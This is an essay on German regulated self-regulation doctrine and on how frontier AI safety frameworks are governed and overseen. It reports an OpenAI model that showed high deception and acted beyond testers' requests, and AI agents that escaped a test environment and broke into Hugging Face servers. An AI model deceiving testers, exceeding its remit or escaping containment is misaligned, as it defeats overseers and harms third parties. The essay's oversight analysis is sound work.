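# German regulated self-regulation doctrine and the oversight of frontier AI safety frameworks

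## What regulated self-regulation is

Regulated self-regulation (*regulierte Selbstregulierung*) is a concept from German public law. It covers rules that private bodies write or enforce for a public purpose, within a legal frame set by the state. Examples include technical standards and the protection of minors in broadcasting, where media companies do much of the checking themselves. Legal scholars use the concept to work out what duties the state and private parties have in such arrangements. When a company writes its own safety rules, for example, the state may leave that work to the company but stays responsible for the result. This duty generally binds only the state, not the company.

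The question now arises for AI because companies that build the most capable models write their own safety rules. A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its central element is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards or a halt. German lawyers did not develop the concept of regulated self-regulation for such documents, so applying it to them is reasoning by analogy.

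### Between command and self-regulation

*Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens* (Schulz and Held 2002), a study for the German government's commissioner for culture and media, starts from two pure forms of regulation. In command-and-control regulation, the state sets out what people must and must not do and checks whether they comply. In pure self-regulation, the state does not intervene because it expects social processes to achieve the aim on their own. The study's example of pure self-regulation is the German press, which polices its own ethics.

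Regulated self-regulation combines state commands with private self-regulation. Schulz and Held define it as self-regulation that fits within a framework set by the state or takes place on a legal basis. A legislature can create it by adding private elements to a system of state commands, or by keeping a private arrangement and adding commands where that arrangement fails to achieve its aim or causes harm in pursuing it. Private bodies may write the rules and check compliance, or they may only check compliance with rules the state wrote. German writers often call the latter *Selbstkontrolle* (self-monitoring).

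The definition is broad because Schulz and Held count even the market as a form of self-regulation. They classify the forms by whether the process runs inside or outside a single organisation and whether anyone formulated the rules deliberately.

| | Outside a single organisation | Inside an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Implicit** | The market | Company culture |
| **Explicit** | Codes of conduct | Quality management |

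Market prices steer thousands of firms without anyone having agreed on them, and a company's culture steers its staff in a similar way. By contrast, several actors agree on the wording of a code of conduct, and a single firm writes down its procedures in a quality-management system. The state can try to regulate any of the four.

A safety framework belongs, by analogy, in the bottom right-hand field. Much of the German and European experience, however, concerns the field to its left, where an industry association adopts a code for all its members. Such a code requires agreement among competitors, which a company writing its own framework does not need.

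Public lawyers usually narrow this broad concept. Collin (2016) reports in *« Autorégulation sociétale » et « autorégulation régulée »* that the dominant view counts private coordination only if at least one of its aims is public. A definition from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, in *Regulated self-regulation from a legal historical perspective* (2015), likewise combines a public purpose with a state framework around it. Two firms that settle their delivery terms are therefore outside the concept. The legal scholar Thomas Vesting objects that this limit turns private freedom into an instrument of the state, which he thinks a liberal society cannot accept.

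Schulz and Held's model case is Australia, which moved broadcasting and telecommunications to "industry codes" in the 1990s. The industry drafts a code, with the regulator's staff sitting in on the working groups. The regulator registers the code only if the drafters met the statutory requirements, such as involving certain interest groups. A viewer who thinks a station has broken the code complains to the station first and can take an unresolved complaint to the regulator. The regulator cannot punish the station directly, but after repeated breaches it can write the code into the station's licence or replace the code with a binding standard of its own, and to that extent the self-regulation ends.

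Schulz and Held assessed how well this worked using documents and interviews with 18 Australian experts. They distinguish an "adequacy check", which compares the content of private rules with legal requirements, from a "compliance check", which examines whether firms follow the rules. They did the adequacy check only for the protection of minors, and found the Australian codes about as demanding as the German rules. They did not carry out the compliance check in full. Their evidence that Australian firms obeyed their codes is weaker because it comes from what the interviewees told them.

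The study also lists three conditions under which the approach works best. First, the aim should not be so fundamental that the public expects the state to regulate directly. Australia kept its requirements for domestic programming out of the scheme for this reason. Second, the firms' interests should overlap at least in part. Self-regulation of interconnection, the linking of rival telephone networks, failed in Australia, and observers there blamed the companies' opposed interests. Third, direct state regulation should be difficult, for example because the field changes rapidly or the regulator cannot get the information it needs. Frontier AI fits the third condition, since the technology changes fast and the companies know far more about their models than any ministry does. But protection against catastrophic harm looks like the kind of aim that the first condition excludes.

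### Where the idea came from

The practice is much older than the term. Collin, deliberately exaggerating somewhat, calls the nineteenth century the century of regulated self-regulation. German states then let chambers of commerce and of crafts run their trades' affairs under state supervision, and in the second half of the century they handed technical safety inspections to private associations. Prussia had a commission of physicians and pharmacists draw up its official list of medicines. The pharmacists, who held the majority, resisted adding industrially made remedies, partly to protect themselves from industrial competition. According to Reich's review of the historical research, *Regulierung, Regulierungsrecht und Regulatory State* (2013), compulsory associations of employers ran accident insurance from 1885, wrote rules to prevent accidents and sent out inspectors. The Weimar state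 left wages largely to unions and employers until it took over at the end of the republic. It also used conciliation offices to settle disputes between landlords and tenants. The historian Karl Christian Führer sees those offices as politicians' attempt to avoid responsibility for rents that inflation had eroded, and thinks they permanently discredited self-regulation in housing.

Scholars disagree on whether these are real ancestors. Dieter Grimm (2001), in *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Steuerungskonzept des Gewährleistungsstaates*, reported that forerunners are hard to find in the history of the constitutional state. Reich explains that people in the nineteenth century saw self-organisation as a freedom that existed before the state got involved, so they regarded any state rule as an intervention. The modern concept presupposes a state that claims responsibility for practically everything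 of public interest but no longer tries to do all of it itself. The state grants private bodies room to act, which they are supposed to use for public ends. On Reich's account, a guild and a modern standards body may therefore do similar work but stand in different relationships to the state.

The term is usually credited to Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a scholar of media and administrative law who later became a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Schulz and Held write that he introduced it into German legal debate, citing a 1995 article on multimedia policy. Collin goes further back, to the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner, who in the 1980s described a way for law to steer society indirectly. The two accounts fit together fairly well if Teubner supplied the theory and Hoffmann-Riem brought the term into public law. Collin also dates its arrival there to the 1990s. By 2001 the idea was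 established enough that a symposium for Hoffmann-Riem's sixtieth birthday took it as its subject and tested it on media, telecommunications, environmental and police law.

In the 1990s, the German state also sold or opened up much of what it had run itself. Post, telephone and energy services went from public monopolies to private suppliers, but the state still had to ensure that people received them. Lawyers called this the guaranteeing state (*Gewährleistungsstaat*), in contrast to the older state that provides services itself (*Leistungsstaat*). Regulated self-regulation became one of the guaranteeing state's main tools, though in some circumstances the state must step back in.

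Another, more sceptical reason for the shift was the accumulated evidence from research on regulation that commands often fail. According to Schulz and Held, they fail because the state knows too little, companies resist or evade them, and globalisation lets companies move to a more convenient jurisdiction. Statutes also cannot compel initiative or a sense of responsibility. These arguments about effectiveness explain why a government might want private help, but not what it owes the public once it has accepted that help.

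### Co-regulation and enforced self-regulation

In her chapter of *Self-regulation in Private Law in Japan and Germany* (Baum, Bälz and Dernauer, 2018), Petra Buck-Heeb found no uniform definition of any of the related terms, in Germany or elsewhere.

The EU prefers the term "co-regulation". A 2003 agreement between the EU institutions used it for cases in which a legislative act sets objectives and entrusts recognised private parties, such as businesses or associations, with achieving them. Some German scholars treat this as one form of regulated self-regulation. Others distinguish the two by the balance of power. In co-regulation, they argue, the state and private parties cooperate as equals, while in regulated self-regulation the state supervises and partly instructs the private parties. Schulz and Held avoid "co-regulation" because writers use it inconsistently, and they use "regulated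 self-regulation" as the umbrella term, as this report does.

"Enforced self-regulation" is narrower and comes from the English-language literature, above all *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. In their model, the state gets each company to write its own code spelling out the statutory aims for that company and to set up an independent internal control. No industry association acts as an intermediary, and the public authority mainly checks whether the internal control works. This is the closest match in the older literature to a law requiring AI companies to have safety frameworks. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that soft methods work best when the regulator has severe and varied sanctions in reserve, and Schulz and Held treat this as one of the better-tested findings in the field.

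Buck-Heeb describes a scale that is more useful than the labels because it ranks self-regulation by how much pressure the state applies. Self-regulation is voluntary if the state plays no part, and coerced if firms write rules to head off a law that the government has threatened. At the next step, the rules need the state's approval. At the far end, the state orders a private body to make the rules and sets the framework for them. A company can therefore publish a safety framework "voluntarily" and still be acting under state pressure.

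Her German examples show how the weaker forms can give way to legislation. Both involved promises that nobody could enforce. The banking industry's central committee promised a payment account for every citizen and asked its members to provide it. Most did not, and since June 2016 a statute implementing an EU directive has given consumers a right to a basic account. Business also pledged to bring more women onto supervisory boards, the bodies that oversee a German company's management. The number of women barely changed, and parliament imposed a quota of 30 per cent on large listed companies.

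### The German legal vocabulary

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*) of 1949, opens with a list of basic rights that directly bind parliament, the administration and the courts. They include the rights to life and bodily integrity and the freedom to pursue an occupation. The Federal Constitutional Court enforces these rights and can strike down statutes. Anyone who believes that a public authority has violated their basic rights can file a complaint there after exhausting ordinary legal remedies. Many of the rules in the following sections come from this court's decisions.

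In one of those decisions, a case about German spelling reform that Reich cites, the court held that the state has a general power to act for the common good and does not need a constitutional clause authorising each measure. The Basic Law limits who may act and how far they may go. A German legislature would therefore not have to prove that a new technology is a matter for the state before regulating it.

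Three kinds of legal text come up constantly, and the example of a steam boiler shows how they differ. A statute is a general rule that parliament passes, such as a ban on operating boilers that endanger workers. An administrative act (*Verwaltungsakt*) is an authority's binding decision in a single case, such as an order to one factory to shut down its boiler. The factory can challenge that order in an administrative court. A private technical standard might specify how thick the boiler's wall should be. The best-known publisher of such standards in Germany is the German Institute for Standardization (DIN), a private association.

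A standard of this kind is not law, however expert it may be. Buck-Heeb notes that, on the prevailing German view, only the state makes law, and private parties on their own can produce only non-binding rules. Germany has more than 20,000 technical rules, and engineers still follow them every day because a contract requires it, because a statute refers to them, or because they are good. A safety framework is likewise a private rule, which its author wrote for itself, and it is not binding until a statute, an EU regulation or a contract makes it so.

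## What company safety frameworks promise and who controls them

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have since published one. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (current version 3.4, July 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026). Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025.

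### From threat to release decision

A company may worry that someone with ordinary scientific training could use its model to make a biological weapon. It then has to say how capable a model must be before that threat becomes real. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets this capability threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use such a weapon. Staff test whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, Anthropic applies safeguards. It runs classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them. Executives then decide whether to release the model.

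*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what this chain would look like if AI companies managed risk as the aviation and nuclear industries do. A company would first state the most harm it is prepared to accept and how likely that harm may be. It would then choose one measure of danger and one measure of how well its protections work. Once the danger measure passed a set value, the protections would also have to reach a set value, and if they could not, the company would pause. An outsider could check each step, whereas the actual frameworks leave much more to judgement.

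OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and during the development of one that reaches Critical. The company itself decides whether a model may have reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

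Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in much the same way. The company calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes further precautions.

The hardest threshold to measure is the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and still faster progress seems likely to follow. If computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, models become the equivalent of 3 × 3 = 9 times larger. A year at double speed would bring two years of that progress, making models the equivalent of 9 × 9 = 81 times larger.

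On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in a share prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

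Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough tests of how its models behave. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including making a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing the model. It writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

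### Who decides at each company

No public authority has to approve what the three companies write before it takes effect.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on who can change its safety policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

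Fewer people hold day-to-day control. Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any development and release plans that depend on it. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report themselves only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create.

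Anthropic has two kinds of third-party review. About once a year, it commissions an outsider to check whether it followed its main procedures. In the terms Schulz and Held used for the Australian industry codes, this is a narrow compliance check, since the reviewer does not judge whether the outcome was safe. The second kind comes closer to an adequacy check, because outside experts read a fuller version of the Risk Report and publish their opinion of its reasoning. Anthropic has to arrange this review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important evidence. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold. The Trust can request a review in other cases and has to approve the reviewers.

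Reviewers can publicly disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Readers cannot easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up.

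The public also depends on companies to report their own lapses. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, puts the gap at eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but outsiders had no obvious way to discover it.

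At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks deeper testing of a release is warranted and feasible.

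OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its own requirements. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that it might adjust them if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the update, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, though it welcomes a stricter security standard and a new type of capability level. In *Frontier Safety*, Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". It does not commit in that document to a fixed schedule of outside reviews, whereas Anthropic commits to one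 for its procedures.

A company's voluntary safety framework may be separate from the document that a regulator enforces. California and the EU now require some developers to have safety frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit those laws. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, also covering internal practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. A company can therefore weaken its voluntary commitments without necessarily violating its legal obligations.

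### How companies have changed their promises

The biggest loosening came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, traces the commitment to pause to the first version, from 2023, in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

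Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same argument to TIME. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as making its decisions more transparent, since the new version introduced the Risk Reports.

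Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. The promise therefore gives the least protection in a close race with careless rivals, which is when many people would most want someone to stop. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would not help much in that situation, but says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

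Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. One critic replied that in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees on the subject, they told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks whether Anthropic benefited from people who had believed its promises. So the dispute is only partly about whether it makes sense for one company to pause alone. Even if Karnofsky is right about that, people who relied on the old promise would still have lost something without having a say.

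Smaller revisions have gone in both directions. Anthropic (2026) lists them publicly up to May 2026. In April the company gave the Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the group of employees who see the completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, saying that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. In the same version it committed to disclosing, at least in general terms, whenever it removes material from the public report.

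An older episode shows the difficulty of letting a company write the rules it must follow. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it reported the lapse and extended the interval to six months. It explained that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that the delay had improved their quality. The extension may well have been the right decision, but a factory that missed an inspection deadline would have to persuade the authority before the deadline could be changed, even if it had a good reason.

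In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking mass manipulation as a risk under its safety framework, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI said that risks from persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed to OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their beliefs or interests. He granted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

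Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it was adding a capability level for harmful manipulation. Two of the leading developers thus reached opposite conclusions in the same year about whether much the same danger belonged in a safety framework. Nobody outside the companies was responsible for deciding which of them was right.

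### How the frameworks score

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI is the most detailed comparison of what companies have committed to. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and published their reasoning for all 780 grades.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

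| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Companies cannot easily blame immature science for this, because they could copy methods from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

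On risk analysis, by contrast, even the best practices combined score only 39 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it accepts. The companies wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risks without saying how to measure them. They also used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promise.

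The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They graded documents, not conduct, so a company may do more or less than it writes down. They measured whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and some of the scoring was subjective. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy they scored. Still, they conclude that the frameworks currently serve better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. That conclusion seems well supported because it depends on the wording of the documents, which the study examined.

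### Two decisions at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI made one decision that is a reason to trust company control and another that many people saw as a reason to doubt it.

On 28 September, after a Wall Street Journal report earlier that day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Gangwar writes that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked of it without checking back for instructions (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after a release.

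This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a commercially valuable product, since no authority had ordered OpenAI to withhold the model and the company faced competition. But the public has mainly OpenAI's word for what the tests found and how bad the results were. The reasons Jain gave also concern how the model behaves, whereas the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, so someone who had read only the thresholds could not have predicted the decision. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, outsiders might never have learned that its release had been in question.

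The other decision was OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. OpenAI first accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures, in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October it spoke of a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

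The three researchers disagree. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that they wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

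Outsiders can't easily judge who is right because OpenAI has not said specifically what the three researchers did wrong. They may have broken a legitimate confidentiality rule while trying to do useful safety work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. This matters for third-party review because reviewers depend on employees who know where to look. If the company alone decides what employees may tell a reviewer, and can dismiss them for getting it wrong, cautious employees will say less. The three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

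Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff who report possible violations of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement clauses that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Those promises do not clearly cover an employee accused of giving confidential information to an evaluator.

### Should companies write the rules themselves?

The best argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is expertise. A company's staff see test results and training methods long before anyone else, and they can change a rule quickly once it turns out to be wrong. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each of them. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, a pace that a legislature could hardly match.

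Companies also adopted safety frameworks before legislators acted. GovAI notes that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

But the company that writes the rule also bears the burden of obeying it. It may set a threshold too high or interpret its test results generously, even if everyone there acts in good faith. Competition makes this problem worse, as Anthropic itself argued when it gave up its commitment to pause. A company that can correct a bad rule within weeks can also drop an inconvenient one that quickly.

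Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Its chief executive has also proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A rule for everyone would remove the disadvantage of being the only careful developer, so these positions may also serve the company's interests, though that doesn't make them wrong.

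I think companies' expertise is a good reason for them to help write the rules, but not for them to approve the rules, judge their own compliance, or change the rules when they become burdensome. The Australian regulators that Schulz and Held studied also left the drafting to industry, but kept the power to refuse or replace a code.

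## The responsibility the state keeps

A statute gave the Australian regulators the power to replace a failing industry code. German lawyers first ask whether the state must keep such a power at all. The answer depends on the state's residual responsibility, which is what it still owes after handing a task to private bodies. This covers guarantee responsibility (*Gewährleistungsverantwortung*), the duty to ensure that those bodies do the task adequately, and fallback responsibility (*Auffangverantwortung*), the duty to step in when they fail.

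No German authority has asked an AI company to write a safety framework. Whether the state has any duties regarding these frameworks therefore depends on where such duties come from.

### From doing a task to guaranteeing it

Reinke's (2010) doctoral thesis on privatised forensic hospitals in Brandenburg, *Privatisierung des Maßregelvollzugs*, begins with the case in which the state does everything itself, from setting the aim to carrying out the work. Reinke calls this *Erfüllungsverantwortung*, or performance responsibility. The state then has to keep enough staff and equipment for the job.

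Under guarantee responsibility, private bodies do the work and the state steers them. The state can pass rules, select qualified partners, inspect, advise, offer financial incentives and evaluate the results. Under fallback responsibility, the state's performance responsibility revives if the private operator cannot do the task properly in the long run. The state has to prepare for this, for instance by reserving a right to revoke the operator's powers or end the contract, or by keeping a public service running alongside the private one.

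Other scholars distinguish more finely between responsibilities for regulating, supervising and observing. Reinke groups them all under guarantee responsibility, because each describes what the state must do to secure a public aim when somebody else does the work.

A task usually moves away from the state because politicians decide to privatise it. The German post office, for example, became a state-owned company before the state sold shares in it. A task can move back if private actors fail at it, or because of the nature of the work. The more often and more deeply the work intrudes on people's basic rights, the closer guarantee responsibility comes to performance responsibility, until the state may have to do the work itself. Reinke models this on the essential-matters rule, which requires parliament itself to take the decisions that matter most for basic rights.

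Franzius (2008), in *Gewährleistungsrecht als Erscheinungsform des Verwaltungsrechts*, treats fallback responsibility as a burden of justification, so a state that has limited itself to guaranteeing a result needs a reason to resume providing it directly.

Brandenburg wrote the idea into its 2004 law on the organisation of the administration, under which third parties should carry out the state's tasks where the law allows it, especially if this costs no more. But Reinke reports that, according to the government's explanation of the bill, the principle could apply only to a limited extent to averting danger, because the administration must be able to react quickly and with lasting effect. Safety frameworks deal with dangers that require this kind of reaction.

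Frontier AI safety frameworks also fit the usual pattern badly because the state never wrote safety rules for frontier AI and so had nothing to privatise. The doctrine may still apply, since Reinke describes a responsibility that stays with the state *or first arises* when private parties get involved. Martin Burgi, a public lawyer whom Reinke cites, recognises guarantee responsibility only for tasks that the state is obliged to take on. On Burgi's view, the state would have this responsibility for frontier AI only if the constitution obliges it to protect people from dangerous AI.

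### Where the duties come from

The Basic Law contains guarantees for a few sectors: air traffic control (Article 87d), the railways (Article 87e), and post and telecommunications (Article 87f). It has none for AI, so any state duty there has to come from its general provisions.

The most important provision is the first sentence of Article 2(2), which protects life and physical integrity. It forbids the state to harm people, and the Federal Constitutional Court also derives from it a duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*) them from harm by others. The headnotes to the Court's *Climate Change* (2021) order confirm that this protection covers environmental harm, whoever or whatever causes it. The duty can also extend to future generations. If a criminal used an AI model to make a biological weapon, the victims' lives would clearly fall within Article 2(2), even though the state had played no part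 and the company had not intended the harm.

The democracy principle in Article 20(2) is stricter but covers much less. Every official decision must be traceable to the will of the people. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) described this link as running through parliamentary elections, the statutes parliament passes, parliament's influence on the government, and the government's power to direct the administration. The more deeply a decision affects basic rights, the stronger the link has to be.

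The related Article 33(4) generally reserves the permanent exercise of official powers for civil servants. Both provisions apply only when someone exercises public authority. A company does not do so when it decides to release a model, however serious the consequences, so its executives need no democratic mandate. Under a purely voluntary safety framework, the main constitutional source of the state's responsibility is therefore its duty to protect.

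### How courts review a failure to protect

The legislature has to provide a minimum of protection. German lawyers call this the *Untermaßverbot*, the ban on inadequate protection. The courts set the minimum low, because there are usually many ways to protect people and choosing among them is a political decision.

In the climate case, the Federal Constitutional Court said it would find a breach of the state's duty to protect if the state had taken no precautions, if its measures were manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the goal, or if they fell significantly short of the goal. The court said that cutting greenhouse gas emissions without aiming for climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable. The German statute did aim for climate neutrality, and the court found no breach.

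People in Nepal and Bangladesh had also complained that the statute cut emissions too little. Müller-Franken reports in *Mit dem Klima lässt sich nicht verhandeln* that the court rejected their complaints because Germany had not violated its duty to protect them. The victory for which the case is famous concerned another point. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the statute did not sufficiently specify how emissions would fall from 2031 onwards.

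A complaint about AI would probably meet the same obstacle. The EU has an AI Act and a Code of Practice, so a complainant could hardly argue that Germany has no precautions and would have to show that the existing rules are manifestly unsuitable or fall far short. By analogy with the climate example, the complaint would be strongest against rules that could not contain the danger even if every company obeyed them. Rules that required companies to publish their safety frameworks, but never to have adequate safeguards, might be open to that challenge.

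Proof is also a problem. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear a woman's complaint about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator run by the research organisation CERN near Geneva. She feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She argued that Germany, as a member of CERN, had to make sure the experiments used only a harmless amount of energy (BreakingNews.ie, *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*). She lost because she could not give, in the court's words, "a coherent account of how her fears would come about" (quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). The court also pointed to the overwhelming scientific opinion that the experiments were safe.

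A complainant must therefore explain how a feared catastrophe would happen, however large it would be. This fits the court's 1978 Kalkar decision on a nuclear reactor, which held that citizens must live with the remote risks that remain after all reasonable precautions.

Someone complaining about frontier AI would have a stronger claim than the woman in the collider case. The companies' own frameworks describe how a model could contribute to mass death, and OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Scientists do not overwhelmingly agree that such systems are harmless. But METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July to be low, and a court would take that seriously. The complainant might well persuade the judges that the danger is real and still lose, because the legislature had acted on it.

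### The forensic hospital judgment

The rules are much stricter when the state gives a private body official powers. German lawyers call this *Beleihung* (conferral of public power). It is based on a statute, and the private body then acts under state supervision. The leading case concerns a psychiatric hospital for offenders in Haina, Hesse.

Until 2007 a public body, the Hessian Social Welfare Agency, ran the hospital directly. Hesse then changed its law, and the hospital became a non-profit limited company. The agency held 5.1 per cent of the shares itself and the rest through a wholly owned holding company. In a contract, Hesse entrusted the company with detaining and treating offenders and gave it the necessary powers of coercion. The company had to maintain 407 places.

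In April 2008 a patient had an aggressive outburst, and nurses forcibly locked him in seclusion and told the doctor on duty only afterwards. The statute allowed ordinary staff to order such a measure provisionally in an emergency, provided they informed the head of the hospital without delay. The patient argued that employees of a private company had no right to seclude him. He lost in two lower courts and took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected his complaint on 18 January 2012.

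The judges held that Article 33(4) applies to private operators too, since otherwise a government could avoid the rule by founding a company. Detaining offenders belongs to the core of state power, and nurses who are allowed to use force exercise that power even if they rarely need force. An exception requires a specific reason that fits the task, and saving money on civil servants' pay is not enough.
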